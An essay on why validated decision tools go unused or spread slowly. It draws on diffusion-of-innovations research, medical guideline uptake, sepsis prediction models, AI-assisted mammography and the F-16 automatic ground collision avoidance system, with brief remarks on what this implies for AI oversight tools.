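# Why proven tools for safer decisions often go unused, and what that predicts for AI oversight

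## From tested tool to routine use

Armed forces, hospitals, transport companies and intelligence agencies have long paid for research into decision tools, which are devices, displays, statistical rules or procedures intended to make decisions more accurate or safer. Some of these tools do well in controlled tests but then go unused, or come into use decades late. Two bodies of research examine why. Research on the diffusion of innovations grew out of the sociology of farming, and research on implementation has its largest literature in health care. The question has recently become practical for artificial intelligence, because companies and governments are building oversight tools, meaning methods for checking what an AI system is doing or is disposed to do, and must decide which to use.

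The delays can be very long. In 1601 an English captain showed that lemon juice kept sailors free of scurvy, but the British Navy did not begin to issue citrus until 1795. The US Air Force tested software that steers a fighter away from the ground, and its squadrons received it only much later. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market whose forecasts seldom appeared in the reports policymakers read.

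The navy's delay in adopting citrus against scurvy is harder to explain than it sounds. The sociologist Everett Rogers recounts the case in *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003). Captain James Lancaster gave three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day to the men on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three, 110 of 278 men had died by the halfway point of the voyage. In 1747 the naval physician James Lind compared six remedies on HMS *Salisbury*, and the patients who ate oranges and lemons recovered within days. But other remedies had advocates too, Lind was not prominent in naval medicine, and Captain Cook's reports from the Pacific did not support citrus. An Admiralty official in 1780 therefore had to weigh two small trials against the word of a celebrated navigator. General conservatism does not explain the delay, since the same navy readily adopted new ships and guns.

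A tool is validated once a controlled test has shown that it improves a stated outcome, though it may not do so in ordinary use. An organisation adopts the tool when it decides to use it. Routine use begins when the intended users consult the tool as a normal part of their work and its output can change what they do. An organisation can adopt, announce and pay for a tool that never reaches routine use.

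### The stages and how losses compound

There are roughly eight stages between a successful test and routine use. Researchers must have evidence good enough to persuade an outsider, and potential users must hear of the tool. Someone with authority must decide to adopt it. Someone must then fund it, and a display aid for US Navy officers ran into trouble at this stage. Engineers have to fit the tool into existing equipment and procedures, and instructors have to train people on it. The users must then turn to it under ordinary working pressure. Finally, the tool must be repaired and updated, and each new intake trained, or it will fall out of use.

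If a tool already supported by evidence has a 0.7 probability of passing each of the next six stages (awareness, decision, money, integration, training, use), its chance of passing all six is 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118, or about 12 per cent. About seven in eight such tools would fail, even though no single stage looks like much of an obstacle. For an even chance of passing all six, the probability at each stage would have to be about 0.89.

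Multiplying the pass rates is exact if each 0.7 is the rate among tools that reached that stage. It gives the wrong answer when 0.7 is an average over all tools and the stages share a cause. Suppose half of all tools have a sponsor, a senior person with authority over money or careers who wants the tool used. Sponsored tools pass each stage with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.45, so the average is still 0.7. But 74 per cent of the sponsored tools and under 1 per cent of the rest pass every stage. Overall, about 37 per cent do, three times the simple estimate.

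The practical advice changes too. If the stages are independent, removing any one of them raises the success rate from 12 to 17 per cent. In the example with sponsors, removing one stage raises an unsponsored tool's success rate only from just under 1 per cent to just under 2, so better training or a better manual would barely help it. Neither version allows for the possibility that some tools drop out for good reason.

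Some of these losses have been measured in medicine. In *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011) collected 11 studies of 29 recommendations to physicians and traced four steps: awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence. Physicians dropped away at every step, and median adherence was 34 per cent. Four equal steps would need a pass rate of about 0.76 each to produce that figure, so the 0.7 in the example is plausible. The actual steps were far from equal, however. For recommendations about medical management, the largest loss came between awareness and agreement. For recommendations about drugs, it came between adoption and adherence, so a campaign to publicise a drug guideline would mostly have told physicians what they already knew.

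### Perceived attributes and preventive innovations

Rogers began with farmers, whom he was interviewing in Iowa for his doctorate in 1954. His theory is that five attributes of innovations explain much of why people adopt some faster than others. Relative advantage is how much better people think an innovation is than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits their values, past experience and needs, and complexity is how hard they find it to understand and use. Trialability is how easily they can try it on a small scale first. In one early study of hybrid seed corn, every farmer had begun by planting it on only part of his land. Observability is how easily other people can see the results.

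All five are matters of perception, as a campaign to persuade villagers in Los Molinas, Peru, to boil their drinking water shows. A health worker spent two years on the campaign and visited 21 selected families between 15 and 25 times each. Only eleven of about two hundred families started boiling their water. By local custom, only the sick drank boiled water, and the health worker's explanation of germs made no sense to villagers, who could not see how such a small creature could hurt a grown person. Boiling had plenty of relative advantage as a health measure, but it failed because it was not compatible with the villagers' customs and beliefs.

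According to Rogers, most people judge an innovation by the opinion of someone like themselves who has already tried it, rather than by scientific studies of its consequences, although the very first adopters may use such studies. A good trial of a tool therefore carries little weight with most of its intended users if no colleague they respect uses it.

Farmers and householders decide for themselves whether to adopt a tool, but in an organisation an official often makes that choice. This authority decision binds employees who may have had little or no say in it. Rogers divides an individual's path into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation, and he notes that an order from above can make the decision come before persuasion. The organisation has then adopted the tool, but its intended users are still unconvinced.

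Most safety tools are also harder to spread because they are preventive innovations. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, describes these as requiring action at one time to avoid an unwanted condition later, and attributes their slow spread partly to the delayed reward. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) lists low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as hard cases. A bigger problem with many preventive innovations is that nobody can point to the reward, because it is an event that does not happen.

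A year without a serious accident is weak evidence that a safety tool works. Suppose an operator has one serious accident a year on average, and a tool halves that rate. If accidents are independent, the operator has a 37 per cent chance of an accident-free year without the tool and a 61 per cent chance with it. If the starting rate is one accident in twenty years, the chances are 95 and 98 per cent, and a clean year is nearly worthless as evidence. Meanwhile, the manager bears the tool's cost and the nuisance of any false warnings every week.

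The benefit of prevention can be easy to see when the harm is common. Scurvy killed so many men that the effect of lemon juice showed in the difference between Lancaster's ships within one voyage. The benefit is hardest to see when the harm is rare, which is also when learning from its own accidents would be most damaging to an organisation.

### What the health-service evidence adds

The broadest test of these ideas is *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations* (Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues, 2004), a review that the UK Department of Health commissioned for its programme to modernise the National Health Service. The review drew on 13 research traditions and more than 200 empirical studies, and graded the evidence for each conclusion. It found good support for Rogers's attributes. Potential users who saw no relative advantage in an innovation generally did not consider it further.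 But there was also strong direct evidence that a real advantage did not guarantee that an innovation would spread. The support for Rogers's attributes is not fully independent, because many of the grades rest partly on an earlier edition of his own book.

Unlike Rogers, the review treats the attributes as depending on the users and the setting as well as the innovation itself, so the same tool can be simple in one hospital and confusing in another. It also found little empirical support for his sorting of people into types such as "early adopters" and "laggards", which blames a tool's failure on the character of its users.

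Greenhalgh and colleagues found strong direct evidence that dedicated, continuing funding makes an organisation more likely to use an innovation routinely. An innovation is more likely to succeed when the people who hold power benefit from it, and less likely when individuals see its uncertain outcome as a risk to themselves. An organisation's size, spare resources and other structural features also mattered, but together they accounted for less than 15 per cent of the variation among comparable organisations.

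Making adoption compulsory may increase the number of people who start using an innovation but reduce the chance that it becomes routine. The evidence for this was only moderate and came from outside health care. External mandates increased an organisation's motivation to adopt an innovation but not its capacity to do so.

In the same review, organisations moved back and forth between starting, developing and implementing an innovation, with shocks and setbacks on the way, so the process doesn't fit a neat list of stages. The review also found little research on what happens after adoption. Only one of its roughly 200 studies had set out to follow people as they gave an innovation up. *Beyond Adoption*, a later framework for health technologies, reports that a 2010 update found little new evidence on how innovations spread or last. Researchers therefore know much less about how innovations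 are kept in use than about how they are first adopted.

### The 17-year figure

Writers often state that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The number comes from a six-page review published in 2000, Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. They took nine clinical procedures, divided each one's rate of use by the years since its landmark trial, and got an average gain of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure starting from zero needs 15.6 years to reach half of eligible patients. The steps before publication account for the other year or so of the 17.

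The calculation gives very different waits when it is repeated for each procedure, with each rate of use dated by the source Balas and Boren cite for it.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use (year of source) | Points gained per year | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
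| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |
| Faecal occult blood test | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Diabetic eye examination | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |

Averaging the nine waits instead of the nine rates gives about 20 years. The assumption that adoption rises in a straight line is also doubtful. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve that, by Rogers's account, takes off between 10 and 20 per cent, so the 45 years for clot-dissolving drugs may be far too long. The choice of half of eligible patients as the endpoint is arbitrary too.

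The 17-year figure still spread widely. The US Institute of Medicine's report *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) restated it as "about 15 to 20 years", and later work seemed to confirm it. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found three separate estimates of 17 years, each measuring a different part of the process. They suspected that the estimates might agree because longer delays are hard to trace in the records. Only one of the 23 papers followed research all the way into practice. Morris and colleagues also noticed that Balas and Boren had used the bottom of a range of 6 to 13 years for one step. Using the top of that range would raise the total from 17 years to about 23.

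Delays of one to several decades were common for well-supported medical procedures, but they varied widely between procedures and can't be assumed to hold for aircraft or software. Some of the delay is useful because it allows time for checks on safety and effectiveness. Physicians gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked, and slower uptake would not have harmed those patients.

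### Pro-innovation bias and the study of failures

Fast adoption can itself be a mistake, as it was with lidocaine. Rogers warned his own field against pro-innovation bias, the assumption that an innovation should spread and that anyone who rejects it is at fault. His example is the mechanical tomato picker, which large Californian farms adopted quickly. Small growers could not afford it, and thousands of them had to stop growing tomatoes.

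The bias is hard to avoid, even for Rogers, who named it. He presents the Dvorak keyboard, a 1932 layout, as far superior to the standard one and attributes its failure to habit and vested interests. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had argued in 1990 that the evidence for its superiority was weak and that much of it came from Dvorak himself. If they were right, the typists who ignored the layout judged correctly, and habit and vested interests are not needed to explain why it failed.

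Another error is to study only the tools that failed. If 16 of 20 abandoned tools had no sponsor, but neither did 16 of 20 successful ones, these counts give no reason to blame the lack of a sponsor. Studying only successes causes the same problem. *Understanding innovators' experiences of barriers and facilitators in implementation and diffusion* (Barnett, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2011) covers 15 British healthcare organisations, all of which had won awards for their innovations.

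Studying only the tools that went unused can make passive circulation, where a professional body publishes a guideline and does little more, look like an obvious cause of disuse. *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden* describes a guideline that spread this way, yet 76 per cent of the clinicians surveyed said they used it regularly, though self-reports probably overstate use. The researchers could only guess why. They suggested, among other reasons, that Scandinavia had no rival validated guideline and that this one appeared on the web tool doctors used most.

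## Trial results that shrink in ordinary use

Some tools go unused because they are worse than their trials suggested. This explanation should be considered before habit or vested interests, because a hospital that ignores a poor tool has made no mistake. Some of the best evidence comes from sepsis prediction and breast screening, where independent researchers have studied tools in ordinary hospitals.

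### How an effect shrinks

The patients or users may differ from those in the trial. A model built on data from three hospitals may rank patients badly in a fourth, where people arrive sicker, because it fits the patterns of the first three. AI developers face a similar problem when a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, becomes less accurate on new data.

Sites that volunteer for a trial tend to be keen on the tool. They often have a local champion, spare staff and direct contact with the developers, none of which later buyers get with the product. This may be one reason surgical checklists did better in early volunteer hospitals than under a later mandate.

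A trial can also change the work around the tool. If a research nurse calls the doctor after every alert, the trial measures the combined effect of the nurse and the alert, and a hospital that buys only the software should expect a smaller benefit.

Many trials measure a quick-to-count proxy for the outcome that matters, such as a model's accuracy instead of deaths, or cancers found instead of cancer deaths prevented. The proxy can improve while the real outcome stays the same. A weak baseline is also misleading, because a tool that works better than no help may add nothing to what experienced staff already do.

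Even faultless trials will, on average, overstate the effects of the tools people choose if they choose them for their good trial results. Suppose the true effects of candidate tools average a 5 per cent cut in accidents, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each trial has a standard error of 5 points. If the true effects and the trial errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate of a tool's true effect is halfway between the average and its trial result. For a tool that cut accidents by 20 per cent in its trial, the best estimate is a 12.5 per cent cut.

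### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health record software to many US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. Sepsis occurred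 in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent of all stays), only about 12 per cent of which involved sepsis.

The model did even worse when compared with the hospital's own doctors. Only 183 of the patients it flagged, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. These were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

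Much of the gap probably comes from what Epic chose to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said that Epic's definition had little clinical value, though its analysis was not wrong.

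Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the same hospital to measure how much the model's accuracy depended on when its scores were taken. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also dropped scores from after clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Under that last restriction, 5 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, against 4.9 per cent of all patients, so an alert carried almost no information. Although an order is only a proxy for a doctor's suspicion, and cutting a stay short leaves the model less data, even an accurate warning is of little use once the doctor has acted.

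*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for the sepsis model from 11 sites and found an average score of 0.65, with a range from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where patients were sicker. Epic's end-of-life index also fell short, scoring 0.76 against a reported 0.89, but its index of general deterioration scored 0.79, close to the reported 0.80.

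Many clinicians came to ignore the sepsis alerts, which was reasonable given the Michigan figures. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, there were so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the alerts in 2023.

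Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the critical validation appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review), and released it in 2022. The new version uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a single weighted sum and adopts the international consensus definition of sepsis. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, it also relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommends that each hospital train the model on its own data.

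These changes helped a great deal. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems while the old one ran silently. The new model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site and every threshold. It still scored 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The 2021 figures are therefore a poor guide to the current product.

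The new version still has serious weaknesses. At a threshold that catches 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the test excluded 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counts once but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. All four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied had trained the model locally, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step. The study also did not measure the effect on deaths. As of August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still on the old one.

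Whether a tool is worth using also depends on more than its accuracy. Before the new version came out, MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised study of Epic's alerts in its emergency department. When clinicians could see the alerts, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the gain came from the model and the staff's response together.

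### TREWS and the missing randomisation

Clinicians paid far more attention to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89 per cent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of those they evaluated. After feedback from staff, the developers changed the version at one hospital to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which means fewer false alerts but less early warning.

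The evidence on survival comes from a cohort of 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for severity, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares fast and slow responses rather than care with and without TREWS. Response speed was not assigned at random. Prompt confirmation may be more common on well-staffed wards, or for patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise and treat, and either could lower mortality even if the alert had no effect. A patient who died before anyone confirmed the alert would also be counted in the slow group.

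The bias could be large enough to produce the whole result. Suppose the alert has no effect, and half the patients are on well-staffed wards, where 12 per cent die, and half on stretched wards, where 20 per cent die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 per cent of alerts on the well-staffed wards and 40 per cent on the stretched ones. Mortality is then 14.7 per cent after prompt confirmation and 18 per cent otherwise, a gap of 3.3 points. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove this gap, because it comes from the wards. The bias could also make the alert look less effective than it is, if doctors respond fastest to the patients closest to death and the records don't fully capture how ill they were.

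A better design would randomly assign patients, wards or hospitals to visible or silent alerts. Few researchers have measured outcomes once alerts are in use. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies, only three of which measured them. One was a randomised trial of a different alert in Thailand, in which 68 per cent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, against about 60 per cent under standard care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and reports 19 per cent lower mortality in departments with alerts. That result is encouraging, but pooling does not remove any bias the studies share.

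Regulators and insurers have acted without better evidence. In April 2026 the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared a commercial descendant of TREWS as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, a route that does not generally require proof that patients live longer. In September the manufacturer, Bayesian Health (2026), announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an extra payment for it. Such gaps in the evidence are normal. Of 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorisation, researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission, according to *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026).

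### Computer-aided mammography, old and new

Payment came early in breast screening too, but the tool proved disappointing. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved it in 1998, Medicare in 2002 raised its payment for mammograms read with it, and it spread rapidly across the United States.

Early evidence for computer-aided detection (CAD) looked good. In 2001 Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 mammograms at one community breast centre, where radiologists read each image first without CAD and then with it. The second reading raised the number of cancers found by almost 20 per cent, but the first reading was a weak baseline. A second look may find more cancers even without CAD, and a radiologist who knows that the software's marks are coming may read less carefully the first time.

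Larger studies of ordinary practice found no such gain. Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers detected. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 626,000 digital mammograms read with and without CAD, and found that radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Neither study was randomised, so neither is conclusive, but together they covered far more radiologists and clinics than the early trial.

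Modern AI systems are a different technology, and the evidence for them is much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44 per cent less reading work in the AI group.

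Finding more cancers is still a proxy, because some would never have caused harm. The main outcome in MASAI was therefore interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which they narrowly did. The trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although the 12 per cent difference could easily be misread that way.

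Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers, and any harmless ones among them also raise the figure. The position paper takes the extra cancers, mostly small and invasive, as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but the trial has not shown fewer deaths.

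Gains in routine screening may be smaller. The same paper cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17 and 18 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in MASAI, though the programmes differed in other ways. The software is also changing, so a clinic that installs a newer version is not using quite the tool that the trial tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version of the MASAI software gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, against 87.1 per cent for the older one, which looks like an improvement.

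### Telling justified rejection from a missed opportunity

An organisation was right to reject a tool if the expected benefit in its own setting did not exceed the cost, judged on evidence that it had or could cheaply have obtained at the time. Later discoveries don't count against it. Four questions help to apply this test:

1. Has someone independent of the developer tested this version in ordinary use, with similar patients or users?
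2. Did the test compare the tool with what the organisation already does?
3. Did it measure the outcome that the organisation cares about, or a proxy with a well-established link to it?
4. Is the gain worth the full cost, including the time that staff spend on false alarms?

If all four answers are yes and the tool still goes unused, the organisation has missed an opportunity. If good evidence shows that the fourth answer is no, the organisation was right to reject the tool. Often nobody knows the fourth answer, and then it matters whether the organisation could have found out. A hospital, for example, can run a sepsis model for a few months without showing staff the scores, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. If it rejects the model without such a check, it can be right only by luck.

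Doctors at Michigan who ignored Epic's original alerts pass this test, and so do clinics that declined to buy CAD once the large studies were out. Hospitals that still run the original Epic model have a weaker case, because independent researchers compared it directly with its replacement and found the original worse in every comparison. The case for TREWS is undecided because no randomised trial has compared it with ordinary care. A hospital that declines it has not clearly made a mistake, and one that buys it could test whether it improves on ordinary care by switching it on ward by ward in random order.

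The case for AI-supported mammography depends on how mammograms are currently read. A European programme that uses two readers and is short of radiologists now has strong evidence that AI can save much of their time without a large rise in missed cancers, so refusing even a local trial would be hard to defend. Most US clinics use a single reader and have no second reading to save, so the MASAI trial is weaker evidence for them.

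The Admiralty official of 1780 had good reason to doubt that citrus worked against scurvy. But scurvy was common and the navy had many ships, so he could have ordered a larger trial and learned the answer within a voyage or two.

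## False alarms and loss of control in fighter aircraft

Even an accurate tool can go unused if it interrupts people too often or makes a decision for them. The US Air Force faced both problems with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), software that takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground, pulls it up and gives control back to the pilot. Engineers began work on it in 1984, and the Air Force began installing it on its F-16s in September 2014.

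The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Pilots can lose consciousness when a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 of them in F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

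### How the automatic recovery works

Auto-GCAS repeats the first four of these steps throughout a flight and takes the fifth only in an emergency:

1. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a digital map of ground heights, which the pilot loads before take-off.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.
3. It scans the map around and ahead of the aircraft and draws a profile of the highest points.
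4. It compares the path with the profile, with a margin for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction.
5. If the two touch, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows, and a warning sounds before the software takes over.

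At first the test team let pilots override the automatic pull-up at any moment, because pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft. The team changed its mind, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, because even a slight stick movement in the wrong direction could send the aircraft through its minimum altitude, and a 0.3-second override could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet. The revised design locks out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery but lets the pilot pull up harder. A switch at the base of the stick still turns the system off. The first pilot saved by Auto-GCAS pulled harder, reaching 7 g, and recovered higher than the software alone would have.

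### Why pilots switched off the earlier warnings

Before Auto-GCAS, the Air Force had put six manual warning systems on the F-16, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the systems often annoyed pilots by warning them too early, so pilots ignored the warnings or switched them off. The warnings also could not help a pilot who had passed out. The unchanged accident rate gave pilots little reason to put up with the interruptions, although the warnings may have had some value that pilots lost by switching them off.

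Many of these warnings were correct but unnecessary. A pilot diving at a target on the ground intends to pull up late and already knows the ground is close. Whether a warning is a nuisance depends on when the pilot was going to pull up anyway. Engineers had previously tried to define nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly because aircraft descend at different speeds. An aircraft in a steep dive at 200 metres a second loses 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one in a shallow descent at 20 metres a second loses only 30.

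Flight tests in 1997 measured, in seconds, how early an automatic recovery could begin before pilots found it a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed the engineers whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which such a recovery would clear the ground. The same limit should hold for any aircraft, because differences in aerodynamics affect how long the recovery takes, not how much spare time the pilot wants.

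A warning cannot meet this limit and still give the pilot enough time to react. Earlier research had found that an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery, so a warning that early comes at least half a second too soon by the pilots' own standard. Any allowance for map or navigation errors makes it earlier still. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a warning system without nuisance warnings for this kind of flying, and that the only solution is to automate the recovery, which removes the pilot's reaction time. Burns's team designed Auto-GCAS to act with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare, which is too late for a human to react but well within the limit.

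The designers had three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. It makes sense to put avoiding collisions last, because a system that could prevent every crash would prevent only about half of them if half of all pilots switched it off. Pilots have no reason to turn off a system that never bothers them. Auto-GCAS aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

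### How many alarms are true

Rare dangers make false alarms hard to avoid. The share of alarms that are true depends on three quantities. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that set one off anyway. True alarms make up *bs* of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − *b*)*f*, so:

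share of alarms that are true = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 0.1 per cent of cases are dangerous, and a tool detects 99 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the tool detects 99 of them. It also raises an alarm in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are true, although most people would call the tool very accurate.

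| Base rate | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

Perfect sensitivity barely changes the share of alarms that are true, while cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten raises it from 9 to 50 per cent. As a rule of thumb, at least half of a sensitive tool's alarms will be true only if its false alarm rate is no higher than the base rate.

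The base rate was much higher for the original Epic sepsis model, at about 6.6 per cent of hospital stays at Michigan. Even so, only 12 per cent of its alerts were true, because it missed most cases and had a false alarm rate of about 17 per cent.

Ground collisions are far rarer. The 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 average about 2.6 a year. If the Air Force's F-16s flew around 260,000 sorties a year in that period, a plausible figure for a fleet of that size, about one sortie in 100,000 ended in such a crash. A warning system that went off needlessly on 1 per cent of sorties would then give about 1,000 needless warnings for every crash it might prevent, and most pilots would never hear a useful one in their careers.

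A tool can be useful even when few of its alarms are true. If 9 per cent are true, someone has to check about eleven alarms to find one real danger, which is well worth doing if a check takes a minute and the danger is a death. The same calculation determines how many flagged actions people must review when one AI system monitors another. In a fighter, though, a needless automatic pull-up can spoil an attack or do worse harm, so the designers had good reason to give priority to a low false alarm rate.

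### What test pilots and engineers thought

Shortly before Auto-GCAS entered service, Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed 15 test pilots and 15 engineers who had worked on it, and interviewed most of them (*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked its recovery maneuver because it was the same wings-level pull-up they would have flown.

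Losing control of the aircraft bothered the pilots less than one might expect. When the researchers asked how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale, 65 per cent of the pilots and 80 per cent of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots seem to have objected mainly to interference with their flying, which an automatic recovery avoids if it starts after they would have pulled up themselves.

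Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that several pilots thought Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but that they themselves were too good to need it. Some had heard that the system did not work because an aircraft equipped with it had crashed, but that aircraft did not have it installed. Others believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with something else. The pilots said they would trust a new technology more if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did, which fits Rogers's finding that people rely on the opinion of someone like themselves.

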